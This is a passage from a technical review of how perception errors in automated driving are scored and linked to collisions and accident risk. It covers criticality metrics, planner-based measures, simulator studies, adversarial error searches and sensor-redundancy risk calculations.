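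The study scores each false alarm by multiplying its duration by the average braking it would call for. One detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds. The braking would never have exceeded 1.6 m/s², but it would have added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. This measure reversed the ranking of two detectors. For cars on nuScenes, CenterPoint had more false tracks than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its false alarms were milder on average.

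The third detector, BEVFusion, would have caused far less unnecessary braking than the other two. But it missed the most cars, and its misses had the highest total braking demand. Which of the three is safest depends on how one weighs false alarms against misses, and the study does not combine the two into a single measure.

A perception error can seem less serious when judged by the steering needed to avoid a collision rather than the braking. In one scene, BEVFusion missed the car ahead for 38 frames, and the required braking reached the 10 m/s² limit. A gentle lane change would also have avoided the collision, but only if the next lane was free, which the steering measure does not check.

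### Who chooses the weights

In both the Wuppertal and effort-based studies, most of the errors examined posed little danger by the study's own rules. That conclusion probably holds for most reasonable rules, since a car can't hit someone 100 metres away in the next second. The number of errors counted as dangerous depends heavily on the researchers' choices, as the drop from 2,946 to 47 shows. The labels vary too. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while EPSM calls the same range "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

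*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) adds up scores for distance, direction and time to collision, so someone has to choose their weights. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) accepts the need for this choice and concludes that the most suitable detector depends on its intended use. For a safety case, the developer would have to justify the weights for the vehicle's ODD.

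Existing rules for deciding which objects are critical also give conflicting results. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (September 2026) compared several on simulated accident scenes. Time-to-collision, the most common rule, identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, and the RSS distances that Volk and colleagues use identified 28%. Another rule identified 97%, but more than 90% of the pedestrians it flagged were not critical. An earlier comparison, *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, 2025), found that such rules work in some scenarios and fail in others.

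These percentages depend on what "critical" means, and according to the 2026 study, no standard definition exists. Its labels come partly from existing rules and partly from whether a person could reach the car's path by turning in any direction. Time-to-collision assumes that people keep walking as they are, so it was bound to miss many of those labelled critical. A random forest, a standard statistical model, reached a recall of 94% across all types of road user. Because it had learned from labels of the same kind, this figure measures how well it reproduces the researchers' definition rather than how well it predicts accidents.

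Checking a score against actual collisions would avoid this circularity, but few of these studies do so. Liao and colleagues did compare their score for boxes with collision rates in simulation.

### The case for recorded data

Most of these scores also rely on assumptions about how the car will drive, such as a fixed speed, a braking limit or a delay. An alternative is to run a real planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and compare its plans. An error then counts only if it changes what the car would do. Lyssenko and colleagues object that this evaluates the whole driving system rather than the perception component. An error that has no effect on one version of a planner might also matter to the next.

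One of the main arguments for scoring recorded data directly is that it doesn't depend on any particular planner. A supplier can test a network before the rest of the car exists, and two companies can compare detectors on the same public recordings. According to the effort-based study, its comparisons between detectors remain informative despite the inflated counts, because every detector goes through the same collision check. Recordings also contain real people and weather, which a simulator can only imitate.

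A test on recorded data can nevertheless rank systems differently from a closed-loop test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between planners' overall scores on recorded data and their performance in closed-loop simulation, though some planners' ranks changed. For the collision part of the score, the correlation was only 0.45. One reason is that the closed-loop test also penalized slow driving, so very cautious planners did worse there. The study also suggests that small deviations can build up when the car's decisions affect the situations it faces next.

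The effort-based study recommends its scores for finding failures that deserve a closer look, "not safety certification". A developer with thousands of missed objects could use the scores to choose a few hundred for engineers to inspect or replay in closed-loop tests. The developer would have to include some errors that scored as safe, or nobody would notice if the weights were wrong.

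## Simulation studies of how perception errors affect driving

In a driving simulator, researchers can give the same car better or worse perception and count how often it crashes. Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of this kind on segmentation masks in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*. Most later studies use object detectors that output bounding boxes instead of masks.

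### Driving from coarse masks

Behl and colleagues trained two networks for the CARLA simulator. One turns the camera image into a mask, and the other turns the mask, the car's speed and a route instruction into driving commands. The driving network learned by imitating about ten hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, which reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. In the test, the car had to reach a destination in an unfamiliar town within a time limit and without a collision.

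The detailed masks had 14 classes, and labelling the segmentation network's 6,400 training images for them by hand would take about 7,500 hours. The coarse masks had six classes (road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light) and showed everything except the road and its markings as filled boxes. Labelling the 1,600 training images for these would take about 50 hours. Cars using the coarse masks completed 58% of the test drives, compared with 50% for cars using the detailed masks.

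Further experiments suggest that the number of classes is the main reason. With six classes, 1,600 labelled images worked about as well as 6,400, and boxes worked about as well as outlines. Even with perfect masks taken from the simulator, cars did better without classes such as building, fence and vegetation. Behl and colleagues think the extra detail makes it harder for the driving network to learn what matters. Cars with 14 classes also hesitated more and ran out of time more often, so the success rate partly measures speed rather than safety.

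When Behl and colleagues relabelled lane markings as road in otherwise perfect masks, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%. Conventional scores would understate this error. Lane markings cover few pixels, so pixel accuracy would barely change, and the mIoU over the six classes would still be about 83%. The geometric argument does not cover the error either, because it is based on the size of the object that the car might hit, whereas a car that fails to detect lane markings may drift into the oncoming lane.

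The experiment shows that a driving network can manage without exact outlines if it was trained on inexact ones. A planner designed for exact outlines might handle the same boxes badly. The coarse masks were also coarse in the same way during training and testing, whereas an error that removes a pedestrian's legs in one image out of fifty is rare in the planner's training data. A good box contains the whole pedestrian, so most of its wrong pixels make the person look larger, which is safer than making them look smaller.

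None of these cars drove safely. The table gives the success rates in unfamiliar weather, averaged over five training runs for the coarse masks:

| Traffic | Other road users | Car with coarse masks | CARLA's autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 81% | 96% |
| Regular | 65 | 70% | 92% |
| Dense | 220 | 25% | 45% |

The autopilot does not need a camera, yet it failed in more than half of the drives in dense traffic, so many of those failures probably have little to do with the masks. The high failure rate also makes small effects of mask errors hard to detect. If a mask error caused one extra crash in a thousand drives, nobody would notice it among the hundreds of other failures.

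### Detection scores and collisions

A developer who cannot run every network in a simulator needs a score that predicts how the car will drive. To find out which scores do, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, kept the rest of the car fixed and changed only the detector. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 detectors. Each drove 36 CARLA routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They then correlated the detectors' scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which also rewards completing the route:

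| Measure | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted by distance | 0.955 | Below 0.805 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Shift in the end of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The values are absolute correlations, so 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Distance weighting counts an object at 10 metres five times as much as one at 50 metres. The high correlation between distance-weighted scores and collisions supports the emphasis on nearby objects in the dataset studies. Distance-weighted scores predict the driving score less well because they are higher for detectors that make the car drive defensively and complete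 less of the route.

The last two measures compare the paths the planner chooses when given the detected objects with those it chooses when given the true objects. They predicted collisions worst, even though they take the planner's behavior into account.

Sixteen detectors are too few to settle the order of the scores. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.92 for the measured correlation of 0.770, and about 0.75 to 0.97 for 0.907. Even these intervals are too narrow, because each design appears twice. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores on the same drives in which they counted the collisions. A score from separate recordings, which developers would normally use, might predict collisions less well. They caution that they used only one planner, and another may depend on different details.

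The practical case for such scores is their cost. Calculating them took about four minutes per detector, and driving the routes took three days.

Liao and colleagues took the collision correlations for their safety score from a similar experiment in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). A simulated car drives to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The car brakes fully if the detector reports anything within braking range. They tested 12 camera detectors in 100 runs each, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light.

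They offer a plausible explanation for why their score worked best when averaged with the nuScenes score. In most runs the detector found the pedestrian, and their score reflects how well it placed the box. In the rest it missed the pedestrian, and only the nuScenes score accounts for misses. But 10 of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of the same one, so the result may not extend to other designs. The experiment also counted only collisions, so braking for objects that weren't there didn't count against a detector unless it caused a crash.

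In the 2026 study, Liao and colleagues go further and use a correlation to estimate collisions at a real intersection. They assume 5.48 collisions a year with automated vehicles and ask how many fewer there would be if roadside sensors shared their data. The better perception raises a detection score by 7.5 points, and they calculate

change in collisions = correlation × (spread of collisions / spread of scores) × change in score

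= −0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ −2.8 a year

The result would be about 2.7 collisions a year. The weak step is using a spread of 2.34, which is how much a yearly count averaging 5.48 would vary by chance. That variation has nothing to do with perception, so it cannot be used to convert a better score into fewer collisions. Liao and colleagues say the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop and field studies.

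### Measuring errors through the planner

The idea of scoring perception by its effect on the plan goes back at least to Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. It divides the area around the car into squares of 30 by 30 cm and gives the probability that the car will be in each square at several moments over the next few seconds. Their measure, PKL, compares the probabilities P that the planner gives with the true objects to the probabilities Q that it gives with the detected ones:

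PKL = sum over all moments t and squares x of P(x, t) × ln(P(x, t) / Q(x, t))

If detection is perfect, P equals Q and the PKL is zero. A simplified example has one moment and two possible positions, one for braking and one for driving on. A car has stopped ahead, and with the true objects the planner gives 90% to braking and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses this car and the probabilities swap, the PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If it instead misses a parked car far to the side and the probabilities change to 88% and 12%, the PKL is about 0.002.

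Philion and colleagues tested whether PKL reflects danger by showing online workers two versions of the same two-second scene with different detection errors. The workers picked the version they thought was more dangerous, and their choices agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score 79% of the time. The study covered 75 scenes and 730 responses. It included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so it does not show how often the choice of measure matters. Some workers also misunderstood the task, including one who commented that the car "runs into an object" when the object was a false detection.

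This result does not contradict the weak correlations that Schreier and colleagues found, because they measured the distance between two planned paths rather than PKL, and counted crashes rather than asking people what looked dangerous. However, crashes are better evidence than people's opinions about short clips.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give a reason why a planner-based measure might predict collisions poorly, which is that a small change of plan can do more harm than a large one. If a detector misplaces a traffic cone, the car may take a wide detour around empty road, which delays it by a few seconds. If the detector misplaces the cone differently, the car may move slightly to one side and hit it. A measure based on the planned path gives the detour the worse score.

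They propose to look at how the planner values its options. Many planners assign each possible action a utility, a number that combines safety, comfort and progress, and choose the action with the highest expected value. In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide can drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, and hard braking always has a utility of −5. The middle row is an additional case:

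| Perceived distance of the cone from the car's centre line | Driving on | Braking hard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 m (correct) | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| 1–2 m | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| 0–1 m | −10 | −5 | Brake hard |

With correct perception, driving on is the best action, with a lead of 5. A one-metre error leaves that lead unchanged, so it doesn't affect the decision. A two-metre error turns the lead into a deficit of 5. Li and Yang score an error by the largest drop it causes in the best action's lead over any alternative, which is 10 in the last row.

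This separates harmless errors from others, but the score still doesn't measure how much utility an error loses. Suppose the cone is a pedestrian instead, and a collision has a utility of −1,000. If the pedestrian is beside the car's path and the detector places them in it, the utility of driving on relative to braking falls from 5 to −995, a drop of 1,000. If the pedestrian is in the path and the detector places them beside it, the utility of braking relative to driving on falls from 995 to −5, also a drop of 1,000. But the first car brakes unnecessarily and loses 5, while the second hits a pedestrian and loses 995 compared with braking. For a safety case, the developer would do better to compare the utility of the chosen action in the real scene with that of the best action.

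Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which their measure disagreed with another. The drivers agreed with Li and Yang's measure 82% of the time against the nuScenes score, 66% against a measure that favours nearby objects, and 61% against PKL. Li and Yang present the results of such measures as valid only for the planner used to produce them.

One of their examples shows how the choice of planner affects the ranking. A car drives at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². Their measure rates missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead as worse than missing one at 20 metres, because the car could have avoided only the farther one. The example usefully shows that missing a nearer obstacle is not always worse. But if the car had detected the obstacle at 20 metres, it would have slowed to about 22 km/h before the impact. That could save a pedestrian's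 life, so the utility function has to distinguish between slow and fast collisions.

A planner can also show in advance where an error would matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start with a quick, low-resolution pass over the camera image. They then insert imaginary objects into the scene, one at a time, and record where one would change the planner's action. The detector examines those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with the objects that led to the current action. The process repeats until the action no longer changes.

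For a simple braking controller, the sensitive area is a corridor in front of the car that depends on its speed and path. On three driving datasets, the method produced the same action as a full high-resolution pass in about 98% of images, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. However, the full pass is also a detector's output, so an object that both passes miss does not count as an error.

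The same technique could give the geometric algorithm a better critical region than a fixed block of the image. The solution would be incomplete, because the test grid is coarse, every imaginary object has the same size and approaches at the same speed, and the region would still need a margin for how far people can walk.

### Searching for errors that cause a crash

Average scores cannot rule out rare combinations of small perception errors that lead to a collision. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) at the self-driving company Five AI searched for such combinations by testing two planners in five simulated scenarios.

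They first made the system robust to ordinary errors. They built a statistical model of the mistakes that a leading detector makes on nuScenes, drew 100 random error sequences for each scenario, and tuned the system until none of these sequences caused a collision. Zero collisions in 100 samples shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such sequences would cause one.

The program searches for a crash in two stages. In the first stage, it hides one vehicle at a time from the planner for the whole scenario. If this causes a collision, the program shortens the time the vehicle is hidden as much as it can without preventing the collision. In the second stage, it makes random changes, such as restoring some of the missing detections and shifting others by a few centimetres. It keeps a change if the detection score rises and the car still crashes.

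The program found a crash in every scenario. These are the results when it tried to maximise the nuScenes score, where 1 is perfect:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | nuScenes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 | 389 | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 27 | 600 | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 22 | 706 | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.94 |
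| Following a car in the same lane | 148 | 327 | 0.81 |

Most of these sequences scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on nuScenes. In the left turn, the position error averaged only 6 cm over the whole drive, but this average hides that the errors were concentrated in the moments when the two vehicles were close. The program also learned to exploit the tracker, the component that links detections from successive images. By shifting a vehicle's position a little further in each image, it could make the tracker's estimate of the vehicle's motion wrong. This supports the earlier point that errors which are harmless in each image can be dangerous in sequence.

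The program needed many more missed detections to disrupt following a car in the same lane, because the planner only has to adjust its speed in that situation. A developer could use such differences to decide which manoeuvres need the most accurate perception.

A defender of the planner could reply that the program selected these sequences from an enormous number of possibilities, and that a real detector would almost never produce one. Sadeghi and colleagues found some support for this. When they added further random errors to a sequence that caused a crash, the crash usually disappeared while the detection score stayed high. Many sequences similar to each dangerous one are therefore safe.

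Sadeghi and colleagues answer that isolated cases can still add up. If a dartboard has pinholes near the centre, where darts most often land, a dart will almost certainly miss any particular pinhole, but its chance of hitting one of them depends on how many there are. According to the error model, the dangerous sequences were as plausible as ordinary ones, and nobody knows how many exist. The researchers conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability of these sequences is above or below a given safety limit. Estimating that probability requires different methods from searching for the worst case.

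The search is useful even without that probability, because a developer can watch the crash and find the weakness in the planner. It is less useful for comparing two systems, since finding no crash may only mean the search was poor.

### Collisions on recorded data

Some reported collision rates do not come from a simulator. In a 2026 study, Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data, with a penalty for failing to cover the near side of an object. The collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its overall detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%.

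However, the test uses recorded drives. The program checks whether each planned path overlaps the recorded positions of other vehicles, but the car never follows that path, so the test can't show what would happen if it did. The collision counts are also small. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled images, so the two rates correspond to roughly seven and five images with a collision. Liao and colleagues averaged ten training runs, which makes the difference less likely to be due to chance in training, but all ten were tested on the same few difficult moments.

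Details of the calculation can matter at such low rates. *DriveMamba* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the test placed obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, so a car passing close to a small object could appear to hit it.

*WorldOcc* (2026) gives an extreme example of how recorded and closed-loop tests can disagree. Its simulator represents the scene as an occupancy grid, a three-dimensional counterpart of the segmentation mask that records which parts of the space around the car are occupied. Ego-MLP, a small network that relies on the car's own motion, was close to the best planner on recorded data but did worse than every other planner tested when the simulator generated new movements for the surrounding traffic. The recorded test is therefore weak evidence about perception, because a planner can do nearly as well as the best without observing the road.

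*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* notes that a planner in a closed loop can make up for an error by planning again when the next image arrives. A recorded test cannot show this recovery, so it may also count errors as dangerous that a real car would correct.

As a compromise, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial camera views from positions near the recorded path to test whether a planner can recover from a small deviation. Its results correlated strongly with closed-loop results for 83 planners. But the views are fixed in advance, and *LaWanle* (2026) objects that the planner never receives a view that its own decisions produced.

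### How realistic the simulators are

Behl, Schreier and Sadeghi used CARLA, whose images come from a game engine. *LaWanle* leaves CARLA out of its comparison because the simulator's artificial images and small number of scripted scenes allow a driving model to adapt to the simulator. This problem matters most for Behl and colleagues, whose networks learned from CARLA images, and less for Sadeghi and colleagues, who modelled the errors of a detector on real data and did not need realistic images.

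Newer simulators reconstruct scenes from real recordings, but they can introduce their own errors. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same planner's closed-loop results varied with how the simulator drew the other vehicles. If a segmentation network misses a car in such a test, the cause could be the network or a badly drawn car. A developer could check this by comparing the network's masks on real images and on simulated copies of the same scenes before counting collisions.

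Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. When a program replays recorded vehicles, they do not react to the car under test. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it. *AETHER* (2026) found that, in such replays, the planner is systematically blamed for collisions it did not cause. Sadeghi and colleagues also fixed other vehicles' movements in advance. They saw very little difference from a full simulation in their scenarios, but a real driver might have prevented some of the crashes by braking.

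Apart from the work of Behl and colleagues, the studies that measured how perception errors affect driving all used bounding boxes. A box detector typically either reports an object or misses it, and it may place the box badly. A segmentation mask can omit a pedestrian's feet, merge two people into one region or leave a hole in a lorry. How dangerous these errors are depends on the software that turns the mask into obstacles and distances, and none of the box studies included that software.

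A developer could test this by giving the planner perfect masks from a simulator, then adding only errors that the evaluation function accepts as safe. In the shuttle example, these include missing rows at a pedestrian's feet and errors just outside the critical region. Running each scenario with and without the errors would show which crashes the errors caused, even if the planner also crashes for other reasons. A search like that of Sadeghi and colleagues could then look for the worst order of these errors. Any crash it found would disprove the claim that the evaluation function accepts only harmless masks.

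## From test results to accident risk

A search like that can show that a dangerous sequence of errors exists, but a regulator also needs to know how often people will get hurt. Engineers therefore estimate residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all safety measures, usually in injuries or deaths per hour of driving. Werling and colleagues describe how BMW did this for Personal Pilot L3, its first Level 3 system. At Level 3, drivers may take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, but must take over when prompted. The paper's examples are simplified and use unrealistic numbers, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence of the car's safety.

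### The approval trap

The most direct way of measuring accident risk is to build the car, drive it and count the accidents. However, serious accidents are so rare that a large fleet would have to drive for many years before anyone could tell whether the car was safe enough, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap".

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

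(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A thousand encounters without a miss therefore rule out only miss rates above 0.3%. With one miss in n encounters, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied this to road deaths in Germany. They estimate that an average driver covers at least 250 million kilometres for every death they cause, so a car would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it is as safe. They then required the car to be ten times safer, allotted half of the remaining risk to perception errors, and assumed one labelled image for every 10 metres driven, which gave 1.5 trillion images. Labelling these with boxes at the minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP, and this was their most favourable case. Full segmentation masks can take 90 minutes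 per image instead of five for boxes, which would make the labelling 18 times as expensive.

A software update makes matters worse. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that each update would restart the count.

### Hazard scenarios and simulated encounters

BMW's method divides the problem into hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations where the wrong behaviour by the car could hurt someone. For a short situation, the risk is a product:

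injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In one example, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the automated car doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour. If the developer allows this scenario one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react only once in two million encounters, which is more than anyone can re-enact on a test track.

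Other scenarios need no countermeasure. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead in a traffic jam is so rare that Werling and colleagues accept the risk even if the car does nothing.

For the scenarios that matter, engineers build a statistical model of each component's errors. They might record how far away a sensor detects the stopped car, then fit a formula for how this distance depends on speed and on the obstacle's position and angle. In the published example, these factors explain about 48% of the variation, and the model treats the rest as random noise.

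A simulation then generates many random encounters, each with its own speed, obstacle position, braking error and detection distance for every sensor. It calculates whether the car stops in time and, if not, how fast it hits the obstacle. A model based on accident data converts the impact speed into a probability of injury, and the average of this probability over all encounters is the risk.

In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a 0.0056% chance of a severe or fatal injury per encounter, or 1.1 injuries per million hours. This scenario alone therefore had about seven times the rate assumed for human drivers across all scenarios, which was 0.15 per million hours. Most of the risk came from high speeds, where the sensors detected the obstacle late and the car needed longer to stop. The proposed remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane,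 which does not require better perception.

This calculation could represent a segmentation network by the distance at which the network's mask first shows the obstacle in the right place. The formula does not include pixel accuracy.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a shorter calculation. It multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. For following another vehicle on German motorways, the paper concludes that a target of one collision per million hours requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Rain, an example from BMW's framework, violates this assumption because it shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the distance the car needs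 to stop.

### Three sensors and a shared cause

Redundancy is BMW's main way out of the approval trap. In the design mentioned earlier, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. Suppose the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 test encounters. No misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove a miss probability of zero, so Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as

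(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. It is the average of all possible miss probabilities after seeing the data, if every value was equally plausible beforehand. The vote fails when two or three sensors miss the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Without the last term, the case where all three sensors miss would be counted three times instead of once. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

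Now add a common cause, which is not part of BMW's example. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, thick spray from a lorry blinds both the camera and the lidar. The vote then fails even if the radar works perfectly:

p ≈ 10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The failure probability is ten times as high, and the spray accounts for 90% of it. Halving every sensor's own miss rate would reduce the total by only 7%. The test would probably not have revealed the problem, because 1,000 encounters have less than a 10% chance of including such spray. Ruling out a common cause this frequent with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 encounters without a joint failure.

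Gottschalk and colleagues find a general version of this result. For two redundant systems, proving that their errors are sufficiently uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Redundancy still makes the car safer, but the large saving in test data depends on an assumption that itself takes a lot of data to test.

Werling and colleagues recognise the problem and give a real example of a common cause: radar and lidar can both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. They recommend training the sensors' networks on separate data, measuring performance separately for each scenario and modelling known common causes explicitly. But if a common cause that nobody has thought of contributes to the unexplained half of the variation in detection distance, the simulation treats its effect as separate noise for each sensor and underestimates the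 risk.

Some common causes are unrelated to the weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration errors that shift a sensor's measurements relative to those of other sensors, and software faults that freeze or delay images before the car combines them. Each sensor can still appear healthy on its own despite a calibration error.

### How often networks and sensors fail together

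If two systems have the same small failure probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means the systems always fail together. For p = 0.002, independent systems both fail in 4 cases per million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to 24 per million, and 0.5 raises it to about 1,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations than 0.01. Pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when trained on the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when trained on separate ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit lowered the correlation to about 0.25. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that errors overlap less as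 training methods and data diverge. These tasks are much simpler than driving, so the exact values don't apply to it.

Design mattered more in a driving simulator. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared box detectors on the same camera images. One detector was wrong about 19.4% of objects, counting misses and false detections. With two, three, four and five designs, the share of objects that every detector got wrong fell to 9.6%, 6.8%, 5.0% and 4.4%. If five detectors each had a 19.4% error rate and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong about only 0.03% of objects. Two versions from the same YOLO family shared errors on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two unrelated designs.

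Different kinds of sensor are a better test of BMW's approach. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on real recordings from nuScenes. The fourth column below is a new calculation from their results:

| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
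|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Cars at any distance | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians at any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

The miss rates are high partly because a badly placed box counts as a miss. Distance explains some of the overlap in the lower two rows, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even within 10 metres, joint misses were 1.8 times as common as they would be if the sensors missed objects independently, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. If that correlation also held for two sensors that each miss 2 pedestrians in 1,000, both would miss about 320 pedestrians per million, instead of the 4 expected under independence. It is unknown whether the correlation holds at such low error rates.

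There is little evidence on whether two segmentation networks make the same mistakes. *A Network Structure to Explicitly Reduce Confusion Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) compared two networks on Cityscapes and found that they confused the same classes. For example, both mistook walls for buildings, one in 18% of cases and the other in 10%. This suggests that a second segmentation network would be a poor check on the first, although networks that confuse the same classes can still fail on different pixels.

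### Frames, encounters and drives

The 3/n rule applies only to independent trials, and successive video frames are not independent. Suppose a network makes no dangerous error in 10,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the rule would put the error rate below 0.03%. But if the frames come from 40 drives, and whatever causes an error tends to last for a whole drive, the developer effectively has only 40 trials. The result then shows only that fewer than about 7% of such drives contain a dangerous error.

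Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little dependence remains after the car has travelled 10 metres. This is a rough guess, and darkness or a dirty lens can affect a whole journey. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that nuScenes scenes from the same recording session are not independent, so there can be fewer independent trials than scenes.

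Dependence between frames also changes how dangerous a given error rate is. Suppose a car has one second, or ten frames, in which to detect a pedestrian, and a single correct frame is enough. The network misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the overall rate is still 10%, but after each miss there is a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. The chance of ten misses in a row becomes

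0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

or almost 4%. A frame-by-frame score cannot distinguish these two networks. A risk estimate therefore needs the probability of detecting the pedestrian too late in an encounter, which is how BMW's examples count failures.

Related frames can also make a test too easy. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical images from one drive can end up in both the training and the test data, so the network is tested on images it has practically seen before. Cityscapes reduces this problem by taking its training and test images from different cities.

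### Whether the test data represents the road

Even a large number of independent trials can give a misleading miss rate if the conditions differ from those on the road. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry daylight and one in 500 in rain at dusk. If rainy dusk makes up 1% of the test but 10% of the driving, the test will show about 1.2 misses per 10,000 pedestrians, while the true rate is 2.9. The developer can correct this by weighting the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of the driving, but only if the test included every condition.

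In the example with the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use data from customers' cars to estimate how often combinations of speed, position and angle occur. They then re-enact 1,000 random combinations on a test track. This makes the test representative for those factors, but a dummy vehicle on a track may not look like a damaged van on a motorway.

Narrowing the ODD can remove difficult conditions. The traffic-jam system in BMW's examples does not operate in rain or construction sites, so the risk estimate can largely leave them out if the car recognises them in time.

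Conditions also change after the test. Abrecht and colleagues mention seasons, ageing sensors, new fashions and new types of vehicle. A different camera can also make old test results unreliable, and so can nightfall alone, as the earlier example of a box detector calibrated on clear days showed.

Objects outside the class list are harder to plan for, because the network must still assign their pixels to a listed class. If it gives the pixels of a mattress on the road a score of 98% for road, this means only that road fits better than the other classes. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading such scores as the probability that a prediction is correct.

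Anomaly segmentation is meant to fill this gap by giving each pixel a score for how unlike the training data it looks. A common test places unfamiliar objects in road scenes, sets the threshold so that the method flags 95% of their pixels, and counts how many ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. In an image of 500,000 pixels, a false positive rate of 1% means up to 5,000 wrongly flagged pixels. Software can filter them out if they are scattered, but if they form a patch in front of the car, it may brake unnecessarily, for example for a shadow.

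Like other pixel scores, this one can hide missed objects. To estimate risk, the developer would need to know the share of unfamiliar objects that the car detects in time, the number of false alarms per hour and how often unfamiliar objects appear on the road. A benchmark can help with the first two, but its creators choose which objects to include, so it does not show how often a car will encounter them.

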